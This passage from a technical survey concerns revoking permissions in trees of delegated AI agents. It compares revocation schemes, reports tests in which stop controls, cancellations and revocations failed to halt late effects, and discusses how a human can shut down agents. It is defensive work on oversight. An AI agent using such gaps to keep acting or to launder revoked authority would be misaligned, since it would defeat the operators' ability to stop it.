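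The 2017 framework's printed rules have two gaps that would need fixing before anyone built it. A shield should protect a later grant from either kind of non-resilient prohibition, but the rule that creates shields mentions only the overriding kind. A predecessor-takes-precedence prohibition would then block later grants even when its issuer meant it to be non-resilient. The second gap is in the rules for bridges. A bridge works only while a matching prohibition is active, but the framework has no such prohibition for a weak local delete. The bridge would never become active, so removing A with a weak local delete would also cut off the agents below it. Both gaps look like slips that a designer could fix, but the proofs would then need checking against the corrected rules.

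## Revoking one delegation when AI agents share subagents

Software that runs AI agents usually gives a revoker fewer options than the 2001 classification and its successors do. According to Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA* (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents), such software can typically cancel a credential, or an agent together with everything below it, but not a single delegation. They propose a way to withdraw one delegation so that only the agents that depended on it lose the permission. The "edge" in the name is an arrow in the grant graph.

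### Why subagents have several parents

Developers build systems of AI agents with frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. A typical system has a planner that splits a task and hands the parts to more specialized agents. The agent that hands over work is the *parent*, and the agent that receives it is the *subagent*. A scheduling agent and a billing agent may both authorize the same subagent, and several planners may share one specialist. The grants then form a graph like the second version of the running example, where C has the permission from A, B and E.

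The parents can also belong to different organizations. Protocols such as A2A let one company's agent pass a task to another company's agent. Each company may then have only a partial record of the grants.

Shared subagents seem to be common. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of them contained a step with several parents. However, these graphs come from source code and show which steps can follow which, so they are only indirect evidence of who authorized whom.

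### Which agents should lose the permission

In VERA, an agent has the permission if at least one unrevoked chain of grants leads to it from a root. A root is a source of authority, and there can be several. If G is the grant graph, reach(G) is the set of agents with such a chain. When somebody withdraws a grant e, the agents that should lose the permission are those that were reachable before but not after:

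T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". Suppose H withdraws its grant to A in the second version of the example. Before the withdrawal, H, A, B, C, D and E are all reachable. Afterwards only H, B, C and D are reachable, so T contains A and E. If A instead withdraws its grant to C, everyone remains reachable and T is empty.

An agent is in T exactly when every chain to it uses e. A program can find T by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it. The prototype did this in about two milliseconds on graphs of 2,000 agents.

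This is the result of a weak global delete. If every grant includes the delegation right, as in VERA, that delete removes access from exactly the agents left without a rooted chain, which is how the formula defines T. Liu and colleagues cite the 2001 classification but do not say which of its types their target matches. They present VERA as a practical specification for agent software and do not claim a new algorithm.

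Unlike the weak global delete, VERA marks only the withdrawn grant as revoked in the record and works out from the graph which other grants are still in effect. So if A loses the permission and later regains it, A's old grants to C and E take effect again immediately, as they would under the revised delete that Cramer and Casini proposed.

VERA's revocation is non-resilient because the model has no prohibitions. It is grant-dependent at the level of organizations, because the organization that runs the parent must sign the withdrawal. If another company runs A, H's organization cannot withdraw A's grant to C.

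The formula works only if the system keeps the whole grant graph. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of current permissions is not enough. Suppose H has granted a permission to A, and A has granted it to C. In a second history, H has also granted it to C directly. The same agents have access in both histories, but if H revokes its grant to A, C loses access in the first and keeps it in the second.

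Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of histories like these, counting a pair as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. Four open-weight models got at most 2 of 16 pairs right from short extracts of the history, and 15 or 16 when they also received a trusted decision from the authorization system. The extracts could leave out the grant that mattered, so the low scores may not mean poor reasoning. But they suggest that ordinary software with a full record should decide who still has a permission, rather than an agent working from its own notes.

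### Two ways to miss the target

A *subtree cascade* removes the agent that received the withdrawn grant and every agent below it. This gives the same result as the formula if each agent has only one parent, but not in the second version of the example. There, when A withdraws its grant to C, the cascade removes C and D, although both still have the permission through B. This over-revocation also stops whatever C and D were doing for B.

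An *organization-bound cascade* follows only the grants in one organization's records. Many existing tools have this limit. For example, tokens in the widely used OAuth system are revoked by the server that issued them, which has no authority over another organization's grants. Suppose the grants form a single chain, H → A → C → D, and another company runs D. If A withdraws its grant to C, both C and D should lose the permission. The cascade revokes C's permission but leaves D with one that no longer has any authority behind it, which is under-revocation.

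To measure these errors, Liu and colleagues ran LangGraph workflows and recorded which agents delegated to which. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, covering seven fixed workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow. At least one subagent had several parents in 13 of the 25 combinations, and the sharing crossed organizational boundaries in 8 of the 25.

They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. Subtree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and organization-bound cascade in 49.0%. Organization-bound cascade removed too few agents in all 880 withdrawals whose effects should have crossed an organizational boundary. In a further comparison of 320 withdrawals from a subagent with another parent, subtree cascade always removed the subagent and VERA always kept it. VERA removed exactly the right agents in all 1,960 withdrawals,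 but this only confirms that the program follows the formula, since the formula was the standard of comparison.

The 1,960 withdrawals behind these percentages amount to only 98 different ones, because the 20 repeats were deterministic. Subtree cascade was exact for 35 of the 98 and organization-bound cascade for 48. Liu and colleagues therefore also averaged over the 25 combinations, and found that subtree cascade removed too many agents for an average of 46.9% of the grants in a combination (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%). The errors are clearly frequent in these workflows, but their precise rate is uncertain.

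Over-revocation can affect many agents in a large system. In randomly generated graphs, subtree cascade removed an average of 5.9 agents too many in sparse graphs of 100 agents, and 79.7 too many in denser graphs of 2,000. Liu and colleagues offer these graphs as stress tests, not as models of real systems.

### Several withdrawals at once

Suppose H withdraws its grants to both A and B in the second version. A program might compute the effect of each withdrawal separately and merge the results:

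| Withdrawn grants | Agents that lose the permission |
|---|---|
| H → A alone | A, E |
| H → B alone | B |
| The two results merged | A, B, E |
| Both grants together | A, B, C, D, E |

The merged result misses C and D. They survive the first withdrawal because of B and the second because of A, but they have no chain left once both grants are withdrawn. The two prohibitions against D in the 2001 framework failed for a similar reason.

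For a set R of withdrawn grants, the correct target is:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

The error comes from computing both results from the same old graph. The program must either remove all the grants in R before it searches the graph again, or process the withdrawals one at a time and update the graph after each. Once H → A is gone, C and D depend on B alone, so withdrawing H → B removes them.

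Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. They sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants to subagents with several parents. Merging the separate results missed at least one agent in 21.25% of the sets, averaged over the graphs. It missed 0.24 agents per set on average, and five at most. Because they chose grants to shared subagents, the 21.25% does not estimate how often the error would occur in practice. But someone responding to an incident, such as a stolen signing key, may well withdraw several such grants at once.

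### What signatures add

When several organizations run the agents, a service that receives a request from D must check whether D still has the permission. The service may be unable to consult every organization's records, or its operator may not want to rely on a single organization's claim. VERA therefore lets the revoker send a proof that the service can verify independently.

The proof relies on three kinds of signed record. The parent's organization signs each grant, the subagent's organization signs a list of all the grants that the subagent has accepted, and the group of organizations signs a roster of every agent that had the permission. The proof divides the roster into agents that keep the permission and agents that lose it. After verifying the signatures, the service checks that:

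1. Every agent on the roster is in exactly one of the two groups.
2. Each agent in the first group has a chain of unrevoked grants from a root.
3. No agent in the second group is a root, and every unrevoked grant to an agent in that group comes from another agent in the same group.

The third check works because any chain of authority from a root to the second group would have to include an unrevoked grant from outside the group, and there are none. The check needs the signed lists of accepted grants because, without them, a dishonest revoker could leave out B's grant and make C appear to have lost its last source of authority. The prototype rejected all 40 attempted forgeries of this kind. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took just under half a second.

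The service must know the organizations' public keys in advance, and it must assume that the roster is complete and that no organization signs contradictory records. With VERA, the service doesn't need to ask a central authority about each decision, but somebody still has to compile a roster that all the organizations accept. Signatures also don't reveal revocations the service hasn't received, so the proof is exact only for those it has.

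### The Agent Passport System

Liu and colleagues associate subtree cascade with *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a proposal for signed agent identities and permissions. It was submitted as an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that is not an approved standard. In the March version, only the issuer of a grant can revoke it, and the revocation is irreversible and must spread to all descendants. In the July version, each grant names a single parent grant from which it derives.

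Liu and colleagues treat the delegations as a tree of agents, and report that APS-style cascade would have saved none of the 320 shared subagents. This seems to underrate the later drafts. Although each grant has one parent grant, an agent can hold several grants. In the September version, Pidlisnyi explicitly allows an agent to have one revoked chain and another that is still valid. So if A and B both grant C a permission and A withdraws its grant, C can keep the permission through B.

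D may still lose its permission if C issued D's grant on the basis of the one from A, because D's chain then contains a revoked grant and is no longer valid. Nobody can reattach D's signed grant to the one from B, so C has to issue D a new grant. In VERA, D's permission depends on whether C still has authority from anyone, whereas in APS it depends on the particular grant C used.

APS revocation is therefore global, weak and grant-dependent. It is close to a weak global delete, but stricter further down the chain. It is irreversible, since a revoked record stays revoked, but it is not resilient in the 2001 sense, because B can still issue A or C a new grant. APS has no local revocation that would keep the descendants' old grants valid under a new parent.

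The table shows which agents keep access under each method if another company runs D and C issued D's grant on the basis of A's. H always keeps access.

| Withdrawal | VERA | Subtree cascade | Organization-bound cascade | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A revokes C, second version | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, E | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, E |
| H revokes A, first version | B | B | B, D | B |
| H revokes A, second version | B, C, D | B | B, D | B, C |

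### When one parent should not be enough

Under VERA's formula, any one parent can authorize a subagent. Some organizations may want to require both A and B to approve C's access. If A then withdrew its approval, C should lose access, but the formula would let C keep it because B still approves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rules requiring approval from all parents, or from a certain number of them, need a different formula.

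The experiments used real LangGraph software, but the researchers chose the workflows and simulated the revocations. Smaller tests with A2A, AutoGen and CrewAI mainly checked that VERA could record delegations from those systems. None of these tests shows how often companies share subagents or why they revoke permissions.

VERA also leaves out how revocations are delivered. Liu and colleagues suggest a simple estimate of how many operations an agent can still perform after a revocation. It multiplies the agent's rate of operations by the sum of the delivery delay and the time for which services reuse an old permission check. If an agent makes ten requests a second, delivery takes five seconds and services reuse a check for a minute, the agent could make 650 more requests. Messages and operations already in transit are a further problem.

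### Should an emergency revocation spare shared agents?

Sparing C makes sense if H is only reassigning A, but less so if A has been writing false records or an attacker has taken control of it, because C may have received false data or harmful instructions from A. B's grant does not show that C is safe, since B may have made it before anything went wrong. Liu and colleagues recognize that people revoke for different reasons, and consider it appropriate to revoke everything an agent holds after its key is compromised.

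Even if C should survive the revocation, it should not continue A's work under B's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared worker could otherwise launder revoked authority. The September draft of APS has an optional rule against this. If the grant behind an action becomes invalid, the system may switch to another grant only with authorization, and it must report the switch.

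The 35.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to emergencies. All of subtree cascade's errors are over-revocations, because it removes every agent that could have depended on the withdrawn grant. If C might be dangerous, H may prefer to revoke too much. The organization-bound cascade is worse for this purpose because it can leave agents running without authority. But subtree cascade follows only grants, so it does not remove every agent A may have influenced. For example, it would miss B if B had relied on A's false records.

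Subtree cascade also interrupts B's legitimate work. Pidlisnyi describes a possible safeguard for revocations that affect many agents, which is to require an approval that refers to a snapshot of the expected impact. The system would check the impact again just before the revocation takes effect. Nobody has built or tested this, and the extra approval could delay the largest shutdowns.

Showing H both results before the revocation would be a simpler aid. If H revokes A in the second version, VERA's target is A and E, while subtree cascade would also remove C and D. The permissions of C and D now rest on B's judgment, and H could decide whether to rely on that judgment.

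## Work already under way when an agent's authority is withdrawn

Once H has decided which agents should lose a permission, the system can correct the record immediately. However, work that those agents started earlier may continue. Suppose that A did four things before H revoked its permission to write to the database:

- A put a message in a queue, asking another program to write a record.
- A scheduled a job for midnight.
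- A used its token, a digital credential that proves a permission, to obtain a second token for a helper program.
- A prepared a change that needs only a final confirmation.

Any of these could lead to a write after A has lost its permission, even if A is no longer running. Checking permissions at every request does not fully prevent this, because a request may pass the check before the revocation and change the database afterwards.

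Zhu and Wang call anything that can hold, pass on or use authority a *carrier*. An *effect* is a resulting change, such as a write. A service *accepts* an effect when it makes its last decision on whether to allow it.

### Three accurate signals and a late write

In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, two *roots* (authorizations that the system can withdraw separately) share a remote worker. H could register its grants to A and B as two roots, with C as the shared worker.

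Suppose work under A's root has queued a message for C and reserved a change at the database. H cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes A's token, and sees that A's process has ended. All three signals are accurate, but the message is still in the queue. C reads it and completes the reserved change, and the write succeeds.

C also works for B, so before H stops any of C's unfinished work, H needs to know which root each piece depends on.

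The table shows why no single signal is enough.

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still cause an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cancellation | The service running the task received the request to stop | Subtasks, prepared changes and messages already sent |
| End of a process | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and tokens held elsewhere |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, saved permission checks and requests already accepted |
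| Grant removed from the graph | Which agents still have the permission | Work that the other agents sent out earlier |
| No open work at one service | That service has nothing pending | Messages on their way from another service |

Cancellation is only a request in both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This is reasonable, since a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop. But confirmation of a cancellation doesn't prove that nothing more will happen.

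### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Late effects also occur within a single agent framework. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. These controls pause an agent for human approval, cancel its run or end it after a time limit. None of the six frameworks fully prevented further effects after reporting a stop.

In every framework, at least one kind of tool could still take effect after the framework had reported cancellation. Timeout behavior varied more. Three frameworks allowed effects after a reported timeout, while another did not allow timeouts on tools it could not interrupt.

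Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but the pause held back only one branch of the work while a parallel branch went ahead. A human who then rejected the plan was too late to stop the parallel action.

These tests used small fixed programs, so they show what the frameworks permit but not how often it happens. When Khan connected live language models, the approval fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On tasks from an existing benchmark, however, the models made changes one at a time, which avoids the fault.

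Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the late effects found in the tests, but it works only if no tool can bypass it.

### Retiring a root

Zhu and Wang also place the decisive check where effects happen, but their protocol covers several services at once. It gives each root a number, called its *epoch*, and every piece of work records the root and epoch that authorize it. Suppose that H wants to shut down A's root, which is in epoch 7:

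1. *Retire the epoch.* The system marks epoch 7 as retired and moves the root to epoch 8. In the same step, it fixes a list of the services involved and a list of the messages already sent under epoch 7.
2. *Stop new grants.* Nobody can now issue, pass on or enlarge a permission under epoch 7. Moving to epoch 8 does not give anyone a permission, so H would have to make a new grant.
3. *Install barriers.* Each service that accepts effects installs a barrier, after which it rejects every request that relies on epoch 7.
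4. *Account for messages in transit.* Every message on the list must reach a known service, meet a barrier that rejects it, or expire under an enforced deadline.
5. *Deal with shared work.* Work that has enough support from another root can move to that root. Other work under epoch 7 must end.

The first and third steps happen at different times. If H retires the epoch at 10:00 and the database installs its barrier at 10:02, the database may still accept A's write at 10:01. If it does, it must issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the write before the barrier. It would reject the same request at 10:03. The services do not need synchronized clocks, because each one only has to determine whether its own requests came before or after its own barrier.

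The fourth step is necessary because two accurate reports can miss a message between them. The queue might send its last message and then report that it is empty, while the database reports that it has nothing pending just before the message arrives. To rule this out, every message has a unique identifier. Let M be the messages on the list, S those that the services report having sent, and R those with a recorded outcome. The system can finish only if:

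S = M = R

This compares individual messages, because totals could match even if the system had lost one message and counted another twice. A message that a service accepts also creates new work there, which the system must account for.

The fifth step needs a record, for each piece of work, of every minimal set of roots that could authorize it and which set it currently uses. If either A or B alone can authorize C's work, the sets are {A} and {B}. If C needs both, the only set is {A, B}. These sets can represent rules that require approval from several parents, which VERA's formula cannot express.

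In the first case, work that C is doing under A's root can move to B's root if B's is still valid. The system rechecks the authorization and makes the change in a single step. The task must stay the same, and its possible effects must not grow. Work that C has already handed to D does not automatically move with C's own work. In the second case, nothing can replace A's root, so the work has to end.

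### Why a timeout never counts as success

The protocol gives one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every listed service has installed its barrier, every relevant effect accepted earlier has a receipt, every message has an outcome, and no remaining work depends on the retired epoch.
- *Not quiescent* means that the system has found something still open, such as an unfinished task, or a write that a service accepted after its barrier.
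- *Indeterminate* means that the system has found no such problem but lacks some of the evidence it needs, perhaps because a service has not replied.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the database reports an open task and the queue does not reply, the verdict is "not quiescent".

Suppose H waits an hour for the queue to reply and hears nothing. The queue may have deleted A's message, or it may have lost its connection and still hold the message. Waiting longer cannot show which happened. But if an enforced expiry makes the database certain to reject the message after 11:00, by a clock that the system has reason to trust, the message cannot cause a write there after that time.

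As a result, H may never receive a verdict of "quiescent". If a service stays unreachable, or offers no way to inspect or block its work, the result is indeterminate. H can isolate that service or ask somebody to investigate, but Zhu and Wang do not allow H to relabel the result as a success. This seems right for a safety check, although an operator who often sees "indeterminate" might start to ignore it.

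After a "quiescent" verdict, B's work may continue, and writes that the database accepted before its barrier remain in place unless they are undone separately. The verdict also covers only the listed services, so it can be wrong if A can reach the database by an unlisted route. Drawing up a complete list may be the hardest part of using the protocol.

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on a local ledger. The worker was a real separate process, but its effects were only entries in the ledger, and no real provider took part. All 17 had the outcomes that the researchers had registered.

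The most informative cases compare different ways of stopping an effect that the worker had already scheduled. In the first three rows below, the worker confirmed cancellation before the scheduled effect arrived.

| Action taken | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 of 2 |
| New epoch without a barrier | 1 of 1 |
| New epoch and barrier | 0 of 2 |
| New epoch and barrier, followed by a restart or an attempt from an out-of-date process | 0 of 2 |

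The barrier therefore made the difference. Changing the epoch stopped new grants but not the effect already on its way.

A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 traces that the researchers had altered. The researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints after each alteration, so the program had to detect that the recorded events broke the rules.

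These results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules. They do not show that real queues and databases can supply the barriers and receipts the protocol needs, and the proofs assume that they can.

### Late effects in real services

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested real software, though not this protocol. One test used Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. The test paused a request after it passed its permission check, then removed the permission. Kubernetes refused a new request but carried out the paused one in all 30 trials.

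A second check shortly before Kubernetes stored the result stopped the old request every time. Checking and storing are separate steps, so a revocation could still happen in the small gap between them.

Kafka, which stores streams of messages on several servers, had a similar problem. In all 10 trials, a server that had not yet applied a revocation approved a request and added its message after Kafka had reported the permission deleted. Even after every server had applied the revocation, a request approved earlier could still add its message. In NATS, another messaging system, the counters showed no stored or pending messages after a purge, but a program that had already received a message still acted on it in all 30 trials.

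Santos-Grueiro therefore considers a grant ended only when nobody can use it to authorize new work and no work it has already authorized can still cause an effect that the application forbids. Once every server had applied the revocation, Kafka met the first condition but not the second.

The repair for Kafka gives each approved request a marker, which the request keeps until Kafka has added its message. A revocation blocks new markers and reports success only once the existing ones are gone. In 10 trials, no message arrived after the revocation reported success. Unlike Zhu and Wang's barrier, this method lets old requests finish, but it tells the revoker when they have finished. The full version reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in a small test deployment.

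All these tests deliberately arranged unfavourable delays. They prove that late effects are possible but do not estimate how common they are.

### A revocation that arrives but goes no further

A service can reject old requests only if news of the revocation reaches the component that makes the decision. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

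1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. A receiver confirms the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway, which controls access to a tool, confirms that it now refuses the old permission.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period.

The test system had two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the revocation notice, but the four cut-off gateways kept using their saved copies of the old permission, so 112 of 225 tool calls took effect. None did when the connection worked or after the researchers restored it.

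The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines because the test layout assigned 112 calls to those four gateways. Since the layout fixed the share, it shows how much work can continue while the sender's records look perfect, but it doesn't estimate how often revocations fail.

In a further test, an AI agent chose each action after seeing the result of the last. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When it did not reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, also across 20 runs, and those calls caused 145 effects.

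Liu and colleagues also prove that the first four stages alone can never establish completion, because the records look the same whether or not the gateways have acted. Their verdict of "complete" applies only to the listed gateways and calls, and only for the observation period.

### Tokens that agents can narrow offline

Revocation is harder still when the issuer does not know who holds a permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) compares two ways an agent can pass on part of its authority. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity.

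In *token exchange*, A asks a central server for a narrower token for C. This makes revocation simpler because the server controls each new token, but every request takes time. With *offline* tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, A can add restrictions to its own token and give the result to C without contacting the server. C can then do the same for D.

A holder can only narrow such a token, so C cannot give D more rights or a later expiry date than its own. But H may not know that C and D have tokens. South describes revocation in these systems as largely unsolved, because H has no clear way to withdraw A's permission immediately from everyone further down the chain.

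If each token shows the chain it came through, the database could reject every token derived from A's, much as lazy enforcement does for roles. The database would still have to learn that H had revoked A's token. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices quickly. When Liu and colleagues tested with this standard, the notice arrived but never reached four gateways.

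### What short lifetimes achieve

A short token lifetime limits the damage even if no notice of the revocation arrives. Suppose A's token lasts five minutes, nobody renews it after the revocation, and every service enforces its expiry. If A makes ten requests a second, it can make at most 3,000 more. C and D could also make requests with tokens derived from A's, but those tokens would expire no later than A's.

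For a fast agent, 3,000 requests may be far too many. South therefore considers time limits badly suited to such agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. A token for 50 operations permits no more than that, however fast the agent works. But with offline tokens, the services would need a shared count, or A, C and D might each perform 50 operations. Keeping that count requires some of the communication that offline tokens are meant to avoid.

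Slow tasks can outlast a user's session. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks arranging equipment and accounts for a new employee. The agent needs a lasting identity of its own because it cannot rely on a token that ends with the user's short session. If an attacker takes over that identity, the danger can also continue after the session ends.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. The agent could then renew its permission as it works, and H could stop it by having the issuer refuse the next renewal. H would not need to find every token, but would have to wait for existing ones to expire.

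Expiry does not cancel work that a service has already accepted. If A gets a five-minute token at noon and uses it to schedule a job for midnight, the token expires at 12:05, but the job will still run unless the scheduler checks for a current permission at midnight.

In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the term "ghost execution" for actions taken under credentials that remain valid after the task has ended. They regard limiting a credential's lifetime as a useful precaution but not a substitute for revoking a permission that is no longer justified. They recommend that a service refuse requests by default when it cannot check whether a permission is current, with explicit exceptions for cases such as emergency access.

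### How far the four distinctions reach

Propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency describe changes to the record of permissions, so they cover only part of what happens when H retires A's root. The revocation is global because work further down the chain that depends on that root must also end. It is weak because support from B's root still counts. A weak global delete lets C keep its permission automatically, but Zhu and Wang also require an explicit transfer of each piece of work that C was doing under A's root.

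Retiring an epoch is permanent, but it is not resilient in the 2001 sense, because H can give A a new permission under epoch 8. The new grant does not revive work from epoch 7, so old grants do not unexpectedly take effect again. Grant dependency would determine who may order the shutdown.

None of the four distinctions covers the time between a change in the record and the last effect of the old permission. Timing Indifference does not cover it either, because it concerns the order of grants and revocations, not the order of revocations and writes. Two systems could carry out the same weak global delete correctly, yet one might block A's scheduled job while the other runs it a week later. To distinguish them, a specification must state what happens to work that services have already accepted and what evidence the system needs before it reports that the revocation is complete.

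Offline tokens also make the four distinctions harder to apply. A global revocation has to reach everyone who depends on the target, and a strong one has to identify every dependent grantor. If A and C pass on tokens without recording them, the grant graph lacks the arrows needed to do either.

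## Which combination lets a human stop a tree of AI agents

H may want to stop every agent in the tree, stop only A and the agents below it, or remove A while its workers carry on. H may also need to stop an agent that has permissions from another owner. The table shows the least forceful combination that achieves each result. These entries and the results for each task below follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

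| Task | Propagation | Dominance | Resilience | Must H be able to revoke others' grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything under H | Global | Weak | Not needed | No |
| Stop A's branch while B keeps working | Global | Strong, if B supports part of the branch | Needed while B can delegate | Yes, for agents below A |
| Remove A but keep its workers | Local | Strong, if B has also granted to A | Needed if B might grant to A again | No |
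| Stop an agent that a second owner supports | Global | Overriding, if the other owner accepts it | Needed | Yes |

### Stopping everything

H can stop every agent by deleting its grants to A and B with weak global deletes. Every rooted chain starts with a grant from H, so without those two grants all five agents lose their chains and their access, whatever grants they have made to one another. They also lose the delegation right, so none can restore the permission to another.

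A strong revocation would add nothing, because the weak revocations leave no grants in effect. Resilience would add nothing either, because only H can still make a valid grant. H can make the two deletions in either order. If H revokes A first and B quickly grants A the permission again, the new grant loses effect when H revokes B.

H needs only one command for each grant it has made, however many agents are further down, and does not need to know that C, D and E exist. The deletions must be global, because with local ones H would take over A's grants to C and E, and those agents would keep working.

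H needs a complete list of its own grants, including any replacement grants left over from earlier local revocations. No agent may hold H's password or signing key, since it could then issue new grants in H's name. H also has to repeat the deletions for every database, email account or other resource the agents can use, because each resource has separate grants. Software could automate this, but the usual tools work on a small scale. IETF's *Authorization revocation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, notes that the standard OAuth method revokes one token at a time, a serious limitation when agents form delegation chains.

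### Stopping one branch while another keeps working

Suppose A has been writing false records. H wants to stop A, C, D and E while B keeps working. This is difficult in the second version of the example, where B has also granted the permission to C. The table compares five ways to do this.

| H's action | Agents with access afterwards | Whom B can then bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Weak global delete of A | B, C, D | A, E or a new agent |
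| Strong global delete of A, as defined in 2001 | B | Anyone |
| Global resilient prohibition on A, in the 2017 framework | B, C, D | E or a new agent |
| The same prohibition on each of A, C, D and E | B | A new agent |
| Weak global delete of A, and removal of B's delegation right | B | Nobody |

The 2001 strong global delete takes the permission from the right agents, because it also cancels B's grant to C. But B can immediately grant the permission again, so H also needs resilience. In the 2017 framework by Cramer and Casini, resilience protects H only against new grants to the agent H named.

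A prohibition from H against A blocks every chain that contains A. The chain H → B → C does not contain A, so C and D keep access. An overriding prohibition would not help, because it would also cancel only grants to A. No single revocation in the 2017 framework can remove the whole branch while B supports part of it. This limit is reasonable if B has good reason to trust C, but in an emergency H may not want to rely on B's judgment.

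H could instead prohibit the agents one by one. Prohibiting A and C would be enough at first, since D and E have no other support. But B could then grant the permission to D or E, so H has to prohibit A, C, D and E.

Even this does not cover agents created later. B could create a new agent, F, and grant it the permission. H has not prohibited F, even though F might run the same model as A with the same instructions.

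Naming every agent also becomes impractical in a large tree. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes tokens that limit the length of a delegation chain, and recommends a low limit, such as five. The tokens do not limit how many subagents each agent can have. If every agent delegated to ten others, the last level of a five-level tree could contain 10,000 agents.

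H can avoid such a list by removing B's delegation right but not its access right. B's grant to C then stops working. If H also revokes A with a weak global delete, B is the only agent left with access and no agent can pass the permission on, so H doesn't need a strong or resilient revocation.

The drawback is that B loses its helpers too. H would have to appoint any helper B needs, preferably with a grant that excludes the delegation right.

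H could also temporarily remove B's delegation right, prohibit the agents in A's branch, and then restore the right. Removing the right first prevents B from adding agents while H is still compiling the list of agents to prohibit. Once H restores the right, B still cannot readmit the prohibited agents, but H again depends on B's judgment about new ones.

### Removing A but keeping its workers

If H only wants to assign A to another task, a local revocation lets C, D and E continue. The revocation has to be strong if B has also granted A the permission, and resilient if B might grant it again.

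A local revocation leaves the workers with their permissions but without A's supervision. If A was assigning tasks and checking results, H should appoint a successor before removing A. Otherwise the workers may sit idle or carry on with instructions that nobody is checking.

How the system implements the revocation affects how easily H can stop the workers later. With replacement grants, H must revoke C and E separately. With a bridge, as in the 2017 framework, a later global prohibition by H against A also reaches the workers. In the first version of the example, H could therefore still stop them all with one command. A bridge seems better for a human who may have to act quickly.

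### Reaching a subagent without its parent's help

Suppose D misbehaves in the second version, and H wants to stop D alone. Under a grant-dependent rule, H needs C's help, but C may be slow, broken or involved in the misconduct. To stop D through propagation, H would have to delete the grants H made to both A and B, which would stop all five agents. H's only other option is the awkward workaround of first granting D the permission and then revoking it.

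A grant-independent rule lets H delete C's grant to D directly. C could then make the grant again, so H would do better to prohibit D. Under positive precedence, the prohibition has to be strong, because a weak one could cancel only a grant from H, and H has made none to D. The prohibitions on C and E have to be strong for the same reason when H shuts down A's branch.

### When an agent has a second owner

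Suppose H and another company, K, jointly own the database, and a grant from either one is enough for access. K has granted the permission to C. Even if H deletes all its grants, C and D keep access through the chain K → C → D. A strong revocation by H does not remove this access either, because K's authority does not come from H.

An overriding prohibition would stop C, but only if the database enforces H's prohibitions against K's grants. K might reasonably refuse to give H this power, or demand the same power over H's agents. The owners could instead require that both of them approve each agent. H could then stop C by withdrawing its approval, without any right to override K. However, either owner could also halt the other's work, deliberately or by mistake.

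More often, each company owns separate resources. C might write to H's database and make payments through K's system. H can end C's access to the database, but C can still make payments.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls such an arrangement *federated governance*. Several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, but none can control the whole system alone. H and K would therefore need to agree on emergency stops before their agents start working together.

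Technical standards do not yet fill this gap. According to IETF's Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), existing mechanisms do not adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across organizational boundaries. The draft lists requirements for a solution but does not specify one.

### The Multi-Agent Delegation draft

In *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, also an Internet-Draft, Sato (2026) proposes a protocol meant to let "one decision" stop "the entire tree". Agents act under signed grants called *mandates*, and a central component records which mandate each new one came from. When somebody revokes a mandate and chooses to include its descendants, the component finds them all and cancels them in a single step, so the human does not have to list them.

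The September version has eight triggers for revocation. The trigger determines how far the revocation spreads and who may let the interrupted work resume. The operator runs the system, and the human principal is the person whose authorization the work depends on.

| Trigger | Which descendants also stop | Who may allow the work to resume |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: breach of a fundamental prohibition | All | Human principal |
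| R-2: action outside the mandate | All | Human principal |
| R-3: no response to a control signal | Only those left without authority | Operator |
| R-4: limit on irreversible actions | All | Human principal |
| R-5: scheduled rotation | None | Operator |
| R-6: operator's decision | Operator chooses | Operator |
| R-7: deadlock between agents | All agents in the deadlock | Human principal |
| R-8: suspected or confirmed compromise | All | Human principal |

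Linking revocation to its reason makes sense. A scheduled rotation is like removing A but keeping its workers, and it leaves the descendants running. After a compromise, Sato requires all descendants to stop, because nobody can assume they are safe. The June version had no separate trigger for this.

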